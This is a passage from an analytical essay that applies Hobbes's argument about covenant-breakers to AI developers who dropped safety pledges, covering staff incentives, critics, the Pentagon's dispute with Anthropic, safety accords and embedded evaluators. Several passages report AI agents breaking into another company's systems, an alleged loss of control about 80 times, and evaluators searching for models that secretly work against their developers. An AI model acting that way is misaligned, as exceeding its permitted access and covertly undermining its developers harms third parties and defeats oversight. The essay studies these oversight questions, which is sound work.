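Staff also have a financial reason to stay. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* reports that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion of its shares. That averages about $44 million each, though the typical employee has less, since some hold far more than others and the total may include the founders' stakes. People who leave can usually keep the shares they have earned but forfeit the rest. A scandal that hurt the company would lower the value of earned and unearned shares alike.

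Individual staff may also be losing bargaining power. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study by the company itself, found that by August Anthropic's AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. It also found that human attention had become the bottleneck, because people still have to check the agents' work. So one programmer's departure may matter less than it used to, but the company would be in real trouble if many of the people who supervise its agents left at once.

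### Anthropic's former allies

Safety researchers outside the developers have less to withhold, mainly their good opinion, their advice and their influence over where young researchers work. In 2024 they used some of that influence against OpenAI. After the Superalignment resignations, 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on high-impact careers, stopped advertising OpenAI jobs except those in information security and direct safety work. It kept those listings because it thought people in such jobs might do some good, whatever they thought of the company.

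That was a partial boycott, and it probably didn't slow OpenAI much. It may even have helped the company, because people still went there to work on security and safety. But a complete boycott would have left fewer people at OpenAI to notice or prevent a disaster, so those who worried most about the company also had a good reason not to abandon it.

Criticism of Anthropic peaked the day before its stock market debut in November 2026, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement says Anthropic warns of recursive self-improvement "yet races to build it first", uses its safety reputation to attract investors and employees, and "has quietly weakened its safety pledges". The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) counted at least 80 prominent signatories, and more than 1,000 people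 eventually signed.

Anthropic announced its decision to drop its pause pledge in a long public post, so the word "quietly" is unfair there. The word better fits the 2025 footnote about reckless rivals, which Anthropic left out of its changelog. The pledges were one of several complaints. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the Center for AI Safety also accused the company of trying to weaken AI bills in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight.

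Some of the signatories had not been allies of Anthropic, including Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of its rival xAI, and Guillaume Verdon, who is known for arguing that AI should develop faster. Anthropic more clearly lost support among safety researchers, some of whom broke openly with the company that autumn. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic "is absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's chair, urged people to think twice before buying Anthropic's shares. On the day of the listing, Coxon joined more than 100 protesters outside the company's headquarters who wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement.

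These critics withdrew little besides their endorsement. METR kept evaluating Anthropic's systems, which makes sense for people who want to know how dangerous those systems are.

Anthropic could withhold more from its critics than they could from it. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* says Anthropic's leaders are "roughly" the only funders of AI safety organisations, and that researchers avoid criticising the company for fear of losing grants and jobs. The Center is a party to the dispute, and its funding claim looks exaggerated, since the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early Anthropic investor, has long been a major funder. But its point about incentives is reasonable. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, and NPR values each founder's stake at more than $20 billion, so their gifts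 could exceed $112 billion. Some of that money will probably go to AI safety.

Anthropic's founders resemble the borrower in Karlan's model who pays a friend to stay out of a boycott. Nobody has shown that the founders give money to buy silence, but someone who hopes for a grant may keep quiet without being asked.

Anthropic replied that it had tried to create "a race to the top on safety" and that it remained true to its vision. Twelve days after the statement, it announced the six-week training delay. Nolan presents Amodei's proposed waiting period between models as a response to some of the critics' concerns, though Amodei still rejected a complete pause as unrealistic and undesirable. The critics may therefore have influenced Anthropic a little without being able to exclude it.

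CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that on 12 November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, to stop them from developing AI models. The groups accuse the companies of knowingly building technology they cannot control, a charge that would be just as serious against a developer that had kept every promise.

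### The Pentagon and Anthropic's two limits

The American government could withhold much more. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. In early 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop the two limits.

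Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a deadline of 27 February. He threatened either to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger military systems, or to use a law on wartime production to make it cooperate. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that the military needed it. When the deadline passed, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation.

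The government made the designation formal in March under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports both rulings. In August, a federal court in California struck down one designation as invalid under the statute and unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public criticism. At the end of September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

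Claude's restrictions could cause trouble for the military, because a commander who plans an operation around a tool needs to know that it will do what he asks. Voters also did not choose Anthropic's executives to decide which lawful operations may go ahead. The court's majority in Washington thought the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the contract allowed, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law covers what a supplier does, whatever its reasons.

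Anthropic's position is that it stated its limits openly and the Pentagon could have bought from someone else. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, agreed that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". In the California case, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" and had no stated basis for believing the company would sabotage its model.

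The Pentagon had good reason to stop buying Claude if it could not accept the terms. Its case for the designation is weaker but has some merit. Contractors that rely on Claude to build military software could run into the same refusals, so the Pentagon might have had the same problem with its other suppliers. But the government had given up its claim that Anthropic could interfere with the military's version of Claude after delivery, and the court relied on the possibility that the company would send later updates. A buyer can deal with that risk by testing updates before installing them.

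The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its own systems and forbid contractors to use it in work for the department. It does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. The company asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and former CIA director Leon Panetta was among the request's supporters, according to Foretek (2026) in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would grant one, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

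### Who gained from the ban?

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified military work within hours of the deadline, and xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms. Altman said OpenAI's agreement respected the same two principles Anthropic had defended, but the agreement allowed the military to use the models for all lawful purposes. OpenAI added clearer limits on domestic surveillance a few days later, after heavy criticism. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over the agreement.

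Some consumers sided with Anthropic. The day after the deadline, Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that Americans uninstalled ChatGPT about four times as often that day as the day before. One day's figures do not show how many stayed away, and these customers were punishing OpenAI for taking a military contract, not for breaking a safety pledge.

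Anthropic told the courts in March that the designation could cost it billions of dollars in sales that year. It may have lost some sales, but its total revenue kept growing quickly, so even the Pentagon could not ruin Anthropic in the way Hobbes thought confederates could ruin someone by casting him out.

The Pentagon came closer than anyone else to organising the kind of boycott that Vanderschraaf's model requires. The designation works much like his rule of contagious guilt, because a contractor that uses Claude in military work puts its own contract at risk. But the Pentagon punished Anthropic for keeping to a limit it had stated in advance, and mainly feared that the company would keep its word.

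A better parallel is the man Hobbes compares to an ill-fitting stone, since people may cast him out even if he has broken no covenant. Anthropic would reply that Hobbes meant a man who clings to things he does not need, and that limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons protect everyone else. Either way, other developers could see that they may lose a powerful customer if they keep a safety limit.

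### Who had both a motive and the means?

Safety advocates had the strongest motive to exclude a developer that dropped its pledges, but they had few ways to do so. Governments had the power to do it, and the American government used that power against a developer that refused to drop its limits. It took no comparable action against the developers that weakened their promises to pause.

Staff are the group most likely to be able to punish an AI developer for breaking a safety promise. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. He returned within five days. The threat was strong because OpenAI could replace a few researchers at a time, but not nearly all of them at once.

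OpenAI's staff used the threat of leaving to bring back Sam Altman, even though the board had said it could not rely on what he told it. Many of them may have doubted the accusation, since the board gave few details. They also had money at stake, because his dismissal threatened a planned sale of employees' shares that valued the company at $86 billion. No developer's staff have made a similar threat over a safety pledge. They would probably need a pledge clear enough for everyone to recognise a breach, and each would have to believe the others would leave too.

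## Were pledge-breakers kept out of later safety agreements?

Other developers could also have punished a pledge-breaker by refusing to make further agreements with it. This would come closest to what Hobbes describes, since he says people would admit a covenant-breaker into a society united "for peace and defence" only by mistake. But developers with well-known lapses kept joining safety agreements, and their records seem to have mattered little.

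| Agreement | Members | How a company joins | Does its record count? | Who is outside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (June 2025) | Shows its capability and safety processes, and promises three years' funding | In name | xAI, among others |
| EU code of practice | More than 20 companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. xAI signed one chapter | Signs a form | No | Meta, by choice |
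| Promises to slow down, 12 September 2026 | Leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind | Makes a public statement | No | Anyone who said nothing |
| White House Accord, 29 September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Signs it | No | Amazon and Microsoft, among others |

### How companies got in

The Frontier Model Forum, a trade association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, is the nearest thing AI developers have to a confederation. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* explains that members warn one another about possible attackers, ways of attacking their systems, and AI capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. A developer outside the Forum might not hear about an attack on a rival until it was attacked itself.

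The Frontier Model Forum is also the only one of the four that claims to consider a company's past. Its *Membership* page lists "track record of safety" as one of three entry criteria. To meet it, a company must publicly acknowledge the risks of frontier models, publish guidelines for dealing with them and support safety research. It must also show that it has review processes that could delay or suspend a model's release. None of this requires the company to have kept its earlier promises. OpenAI was still a member in June 2025, a year after it disbanded its Superalignment team and two months after it added its clause about rivals. Anthropic could probably pass the test today, because its new policy still provides for delay in some circumstances.

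The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least a year, so few companies could replace a member that the Forum expelled. With only six members, the Forum would lose a good deal of money and information by expelling one. The membership page mentions no rejected applicants, but the Forum might not announce rejections, and xAI may never have applied.

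The European Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025 and let any provider of such models sign it. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the law. xAI signed at the end of July, but only the chapter on safety and security. By then, the safety framework it had promised at Seoul was almost three months late. The Commission also said that for the first year it would treat signatories who had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith.

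The promises of September 2026 were even easier to join. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how the leaders of four rival developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. The last, Google DeepMind chair Demis Hassabis, wrote that evening that Amodei's essay "points towards the right path forward". The leaders didn't have to meet any conditions or sign anything, and nobody had the power to turn them away.

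The White House Accord does have a text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes at length. Each company promises to monitor its models and ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". It also promises to have an internal team, an outside auditor and a committee of its board check that its controls work. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding".

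Five of the accord's six signatories had also signed the White House commitments of 2023. Wang and colleagues found that companies often could not show they had carried out those commitments. Anthropic signed the accord while the Pentagon still classed it as a supply-chain risk. So the administration made a safety agreement with a company it had tried to cut off from military business a few months earlier.

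### Would exclusion have hurt them?

Leaving a developer out of the accord would not have been much of a punishment. Hobbes's outcast loses the people who would have defended him, but a company outside the accord only avoids the audits its rivals have agreed to. Anyone who distrusts a developer has good reason to want it in the accord, where it would be audited. Similarly, if a country has cheated on one arms treaty, its neighbours will especially want inspectors in its bases under the next.

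Exclusion would matter more in an agreement to slow down. Suppose six developers agree to wait three months before training their next models, and one of them trains in secret. It gains three months on the other five, who held back because they trusted it. Admitting a known pledge-breaker to such an agreement without checking its behaviour would be very like the mistake Hobbes describes. By early December, the developers had made proposals about pace but had not reached an agreement.

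### Evaluators inside Anthropic

The earlier pledges mostly left companies to check on themselves, but developers now promise to let outsiders do it. In September, Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside researchers working within a company with roughly an employee's access. Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

Anthropic has gone further in keeping this promise. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by 15 October six METR employees had Anthropic hardware, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require them to remove specific confidential details. METR can publicly object to a removal as long as it does not reveal the details.

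Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing what Anthropic says about chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic's first named evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for that work and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

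Later in chapter 15 of Leviathan, Hobbes says that nobody is fit to judge his own case. Nor should people accept an arbitrator who stands to gain if one side wins, because such a man has taken "an unavoidable bribe, yet a bribe". Accenture's staff may be honest, but their employer could lose a valuable partner if they wrote a harsh report.

Two reports that METR published on 5 November show how much outsiders can find out. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Previously, nobody would have been in a position to dispute Anthropic's judgment about this.

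METR could not publish most of its best evidence, though. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it says that Anthropic redacted most of what it had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries a reply from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says the full details would show other developers how to speed up. That is a sensible worry, although a company with something embarrassing to hide could say the same. METR limited the problem by listing which kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. (McCandlish also says that this work began before the September promise and is separate from it, so it is a preview of embedded evaluation rather than the first result.)

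### Evaluators inside OpenAI

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Altman had promised "employee-like access", but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme fell well short of this.

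Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, looking for signs that models might secretly work against their developers. OpenAI decides which employees the team may talk to, and the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages. An evaluator who meets only approved people is less likely to learn about a problem that nobody has reported to management.

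*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the rules on what Apollo may publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

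The other three arrangements vary. METR can set its own priorities within OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI concedes the scope is "less expansive" than METR proposed. OpenAI must approve in advance which models and documents Transluce can see and which researchers it can speak to. Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so it is closer to a contractor than an auditor.

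CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Whatever the reason for the firings, Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If so, they are of little use to evaluators.

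Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and praises the choice of evaluators, but argues that it does not meet Altman's September commitment. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. Since the company calls this a first phase, it can still say that fuller access is coming. That defence is fair for a pilot, but it would be much weaker if OpenAI offered Apollo the same terms again after Apollo's four months end.

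### Auditors and board committees

The companies had carried out less of the White House Accord by early December. On 3 December, administration officials met all six signatories to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives them as follows:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will monitor its models.
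- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and "will aim to" have a committee of its board meet to review compliance.

These dates make the accord easier to check than it was in September, when it had no deadlines. But the accord names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each of the six companies could still hire a different auditor who uses a different method. The signatories have promised to meet and agree on standards, so the audited companies will help decide what counts as passing.

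OpenAI also presents its embedded assessments as support for its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An evaluator who studies one training run for a few months does a narrower job than an auditor who checks whether all of a company's controls work. OpenAI may be able to use some of the same people for both jobs, but it would have to give them much more access for the audit.

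### Did lost trust bring in the checks?

The new checks suggest that developers can no longer expect people to take their word, but the timing suggests that people lost trust mainly because of what the models did. Altman made his promise after details emerged of how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face that July. The accord's clause about hacking addresses the same kind of incident. OpenAI named its evaluators just after California sued it, alleging that it had lost control of its systems about 80 times. The lawsuit gave OpenAI good reason to invite in outsiders, whether or not it had ever dropped a pledge.

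If dropped pledges had prompted the new terms, we would expect some of those terms to make pledges harder to drop. For example, a company might have to give six months' notice before weakening its safety framework, or let its auditor publish an opinion on the change. The accord's four layers contain no such terms. An auditor will check whether a company's controls work as the company intends, but the company can still choose less ambitious aims the next year.

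Old pledges may have had an indirect effect, because after four developers weakened their promises to pause, few people would have believed another unverified promise of the same kind.

### Why developers ask for laws

Some developers now say that voluntary promises are not enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei complained in June 2026 that politics moves far too slowly to keep up with AI. The Decoder reports that he no longer thought laws requiring disclosure from developers were enough. He wanted qualified outsiders to test every frontier model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. Under his proposal, a government agency could block or withdraw a model, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.

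Amodei also proposed a federal law on 30 November, when he announced the delay to Anthropic's next model. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the law would make companies assess risks before each training run as well as before release, require embedded evaluators, and limit how fast the most powerful models improve. Amodei argued that only a law could make every company comply. He also wanted companies to remain liable for any damage they cause, even if they follow the rules. Lotz quotes him as saying that federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could be stricter.

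OpenAI has been less specific. Like the other signatories, it signed an accord saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". In their November essay, Altman and Brockman called for industry-wide safety standards so that cautious companies would not lose out to rivals that ignored the risks. UA.News points out that they did not explain what role the government should play or what would happen to a company that broke the standards.

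Some suspect that the leading companies want laws to hold back their competitors. David Sacks, a former Trump adviser, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that their appeal was a bid for "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. A large company can afford auditors and lawyers more easily than a small one. California and New York try to spare small firms by applying many of their rules only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, but Lawfare reports that startups dispute whether this frees them from the extra costs.

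Some evidence counts against this suspicion. The blogger saanyaojha notes in *Dario's Treebeard Problem* that Amodei was already asking for rules when OpenAI was clearly ahead of Anthropic. Some of his proposals would also hurt Anthropic. For instance, the legal waiting period he wants between models would most hurt the company with the best model. But a leading company might accept a rule that slows everyone if it expects to stay ahead, so the proposal doesn't prove that his motives are selfless.

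Developers who want to bind their rivals need not have sinister motives, and this desire is hard to separate from distrust. A law would remove the problem with competitors that Anthropic cited when it dropped its pause pledge, because Anthropic could then slow down without relying on their promises. Hobbes gives much the same reason for setting up a sovereign. The developers' distrust of one another therefore explains their calls for law better than any desire to make up for their own broken pledges.

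### Mistake or pardon?

Two passages in chapter 15 are relevant to whether anyone should have let these companies in to later agreements. In the first, Hobbes says it is against reason to think we need not keep faith with heretics, or with people who habitually break their own covenants. If a man's fault is enough to "discharge our covenant made", he argues, it should have been enough to stop us from making it (Standard Ebooks edition).

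Under Hobbes's rule, the accord's signatories could not excuse breaking it by citing one another's earlier conduct, which they all knew or could easily have known about when they signed. If Google decided next year that it didn't want an auditor, it could not justify this by saying that Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February 2026, because Google signed seven months after that. It could cite only something new, such as Anthropic refusing to hire an auditor of its own.

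The passage also complicates Hobbes's reply to the Foole. In the reply, people admit a covenant-breaker only by mistake. Here Hobbes accepts that people do make covenants with known breakers. Although this is a mistake, he expects anyone who makes it to keep the covenant until the other side gives him a new reason not to.

The second passage is the sixth law of nature, which requires people to pardon past offences if the offender repents, asks for pardon and gives "caution of the future time". "Caution" here means security that makes a repeat of the offence less likely. Hobbes says that people who pardon a still-hostile enemy act from fear and do not get peace, but that refusing to pardon someone who gives security shows an aversion to peace. The seventh law allows punishment only to correct the offender or to guide others. So Hobbes did not think that every covenant-breaker should remain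 an outcast for life, and a permanent boycott that did no good would break these laws.

The developers have shown little repentance. Karnofsky accepted some blame for how people had read Anthropic's pause pledge but defended dropping it, and Google maintained that it had kept its promises. A company may have less to repent of if it openly withdrew a revisable pledge than if it broke its word. Still, it has not asked for pardon if it admits no fault.

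Security matters more, since people can check it without guessing at anyone's sincerity. METR's access to Anthropic provides a fair amount of security, because METR can discover a problem and tell the public that one exists. OpenAI's evaluators can do the same in narrower areas. Neither arrangement imposes a penalty, so publicity works only if partners respond to it.

In one of the Covenant Game examples, a Foole who faced a one in five chance of a boycott had to expect five more covenants before honesty benefited him. If evaluators raised that chance to three in five, the number would fall below two. But if they only made people more likely to hear about the breach, and investors and customers carried on as before, it would stay at five. A regulator with the power to block a model would provide better security, because it would not have to persuade investors or customers to leave.

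Letting these companies into the accord was therefore not quite the mistake that Hobbes warns against, because the other signatories were not relying on them for protection, and a developer left outside would have had fewer people watching it. It was also not yet the pardon he recommends, which comes only after the offender has given security. The White House accepted the companies' signatures in September but gave them until the end of December to hire their auditors.

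## Can Hobbes account for a promise-breaker who prospers?

Hobbes claimed that nobody can reasonably expect to get away with breaking a promise, not that everyone who breaks one suffers for it. A developer that drops a safety pledge and prospers therefore does not refute him by itself. Its success might be luck, or its partners might be making a mistake.

Silver and Garofalo, in *Excusing Corporate Wrongdoing and The State of Nature*, ask whether competition puts firms in something like Hobbes's condition of war and so excuses them for neglecting their moral duties. They think it can, if we are willing to treat a firm as a person, but only when doing its duty would put the firm at a competitive disadvantage. As one example, they cite a former chairman of Allied Irish Banks, who told Ireland's parliament that if his bank had stopped lending before the 2008 crash, competitors would have met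 its customers "with glee". Anthropic said something similar about pausing on its own.

An excuse of this kind would not answer Hobbes, though. Silver and Garofalo use "excuse" to mean a reason not to blame someone who has done wrong, whereas Hobbes's confederates want to know whether they can rely on a man next time. A soldier who ran away because he was outnumbered may deserve no blame, but his comrades might still not want to fight beside him.

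Other researchers have applied Hobbes to AI programs. In *Artificial Leviathan* (2024), simulated agents run by language models rob one another until they agree to obey a ruler. *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019) uses his ideas to study cooperation among agents that learn by trial and error. Nobody seems to have published work applying the reply to the Foole to AI developers, so Hobbes scholars have not tested the applications made here.

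### Were the developers just lucky?

Hobbes says that a lucky accident does not make a reckless act reasonable. This defence suits the earliest cases best. When OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, it had few precedents for judging how investors would react to a developer that abandoned a well-known safety pledge.

By the time Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February 2026, frontier developers had committed at least five lapses, including one by Anthropic itself, and investors had stayed every time. A rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace can be used to estimate roughly how much this record should have lowered Anthropic's expectation of a boycott. If someone starts with no idea how likely a boycott is and sees n lapses without one, the chance of a boycott after the next lapse is 1/(n + 2) under this rule. That is one in two before the first lapse and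 one in seven after five.

In the Covenant Game, if a Foole stands to gain 1 from a breach and the chance of a boycott is one in two, he has reason to keep his word only if he expects at least two more covenants. If the chance is one in seven, he must expect at least seven. Hobbes judges whether a breach is reasonable by what the breaker could foresee, so each unpunished breach makes the next one more reasonable by making a boycott seem less likely.

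However, Laplace's rule assumes that the cases are alike and independent, and a defender of Hobbes can object to both assumptions. Google published its safety reports a few weeks late, which is little evidence of how its partners would react if it abandoned safety testing. All five lapses also happened while investors were eager to put money into AI, so the outcomes may share a cause and may not show how partners would react in harder times.

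This objection limits how much we can claim the developers could foresee, but it doesn't make Anthropic's success a fluke. The company had good reason to expect most investors and customers to tolerate a dropped pledge during a boom, but much less reason to expect them to stay if a breach led to a disaster or came to light when money was scarce.

### Are their partners making a mistake?

Hobbes thought that people who spare a covenant-breaker do not understand their own good. But Anthropic's investors almost certainly knew about the danger when they bought their shares. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company told them in its prospectus that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

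Hobbes notices that a broken promise can wrong one person and harm another. In chapter 15, he imagines a master who orders his servant to give money to a stranger. If the servant doesn't pay, he wrongs the master, whom he had agreed to obey, but the stranger goes without the money. A developer's pledge to pause also mostly protects outsiders, so an investor who gains a lot when the developer drops it may be right that this serves his own interest.

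The natural reply is that a large enough catastrophe would harm the investor too. People inside the companies take this possibility seriously. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". If he is right, a customer that helps pay for the race is putting itself in danger.

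But a customer who leaves alone remains in almost as much danger as before. Suppose 10,000 companies each gain $10 million from using a developer's models, and each would lose $1 billion in a catastrophe. If they all left, the chance of a catastrophe would fall by five percentage points, which is worth $50 million to each company, so they would all be better off. But if each departure contributes equally, a company that leaves alone reduces the chance by only 0.0005 percentage points. It gives up $10 million for a benefit worth $5,000.

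Economists call this a free-rider problem, because each company would like the others to make the sacrifice. The blogger thezvi jokes that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if the company killed everyone, and an investor who had sold both would do no better. Customers and investors in this position can know what is good for them and still be unable to get it alone. A partner as large as Amazon might noticeably reduce the risk by leaving, but it would also give up far more money.

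Hobbes's usual solution to problems like this is a sovereign. Moehler (2009), in *Why Hobbes' State of Nature is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game*, argues that once society exists, the sovereign must punish the Foole, and may exclude her or even take her life. In one of his examples, the Foole expects a payoff of 6 if she cheats unnoticed and −2 if the sovereign catches her. If she puts the chance of getting caught at three in eight, her average payoff from cheating is only 3. Because the sovereign punishes her, none of her neighbours has to give up a profitable deal to do so.

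Some companies might welcome such a power. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes an economic model in which firms may support regulation because common rules make it less costly for each of them to be careful. But the model also suggests that when there are only a few competitors, limiting their computing power can leave them with less to spend on safety.

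However, Hobbes meant his reply to the Foole to work where nobody can force people to keep their promises, so appealing to the sovereign can't defend it. If partners will shun a promise-breaker only when a government makes them, the Foole is right about developers that no government controls.

### Who needs whom?

The threat of exclusion also relies on the rough equality described in chapter 13, which leaves everyone in need of allies. Developers do need other companies. Ferguson (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that the only constraints on the race between developers are "financial and physical". If so, those who supply the money and chips are best placed to stop a developer. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists as significant weaknesses the company's dependence on chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and on cloud companies that sell competing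 models.

Anthropic's agreement with Amazon is an example of this mutual dependence. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the two companies finalised it in April 2026, two months after Anthropic publicly dropped its pause pledge. Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years.

Amazon would therefore lose an average of $11 billion a year in promised sales if it refused to deal with Anthropic, on top of any fall in the value of its Anthropic shares. Yeni Şafak reports that the International Monetary Fund worries about such ties because, if AI earns less than expected, share prices could fall just as debts become harder to repay and promised revenue does not arrive.

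A band of a hundred confederates that expels one man loses about a hundredth of its strength, while he loses nearly everything. Amazon would survive without Anthropic, but it has enough at stake in the company to tolerate a good deal of promise-breaking before cutting ties.

Anthropic has also spread its business among several suppliers. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company has committed at least $475 billion to future cloud computing, and as much as $750 billion including chip leases. At least $389.9 billion of this goes to Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, and Amazon's share is a little over a quarter. Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion by 2029 to SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, a rival developer that missed a safety deadline of its own in 2025. A supplier that wanted to punish Anthropic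 would have little effect unless the others joined in.

Shareholders have less power than suppliers. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reports that a company owned by its seven founders has 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and that business partners own most of the non-voting shares. Shareholders who dislike a decision can sell their shares to someone else, but Anthropic keeps the money it has raised. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, months before its listing.

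Anthropic still depends on other people. That cash and the proceeds of the listing would together cover less than half of the $475 billion, much of which Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the computing power. But most of its customers can leave with little or no notice, and if they left together, Anthropic would soon be in serious trouble. Customers as a group therefore have the kind of power that Hobbes gave to a confederation, but no single customer has it, and they have no way to decide together to expel anyone.

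### What if a developer expects to win everything?

The Foole's strongest example is a man who breaks his covenant to win a kingdom and afterwards needs nobody's goodwill. An AI developer might hope to reach a similar position. As thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus, the company's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI. A developer whose models improved themselves much faster than anyone else's might eventually stop needing investors, customers or staff.

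No developer has said that it dropped a safety pledge for this reason, but people often cite such a lead when they argue that the race cannot stop. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on game theory, quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote in 2024 that "the decisive advantage" of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would tempt countries so much that a treaty against racing would be extremely unstable.

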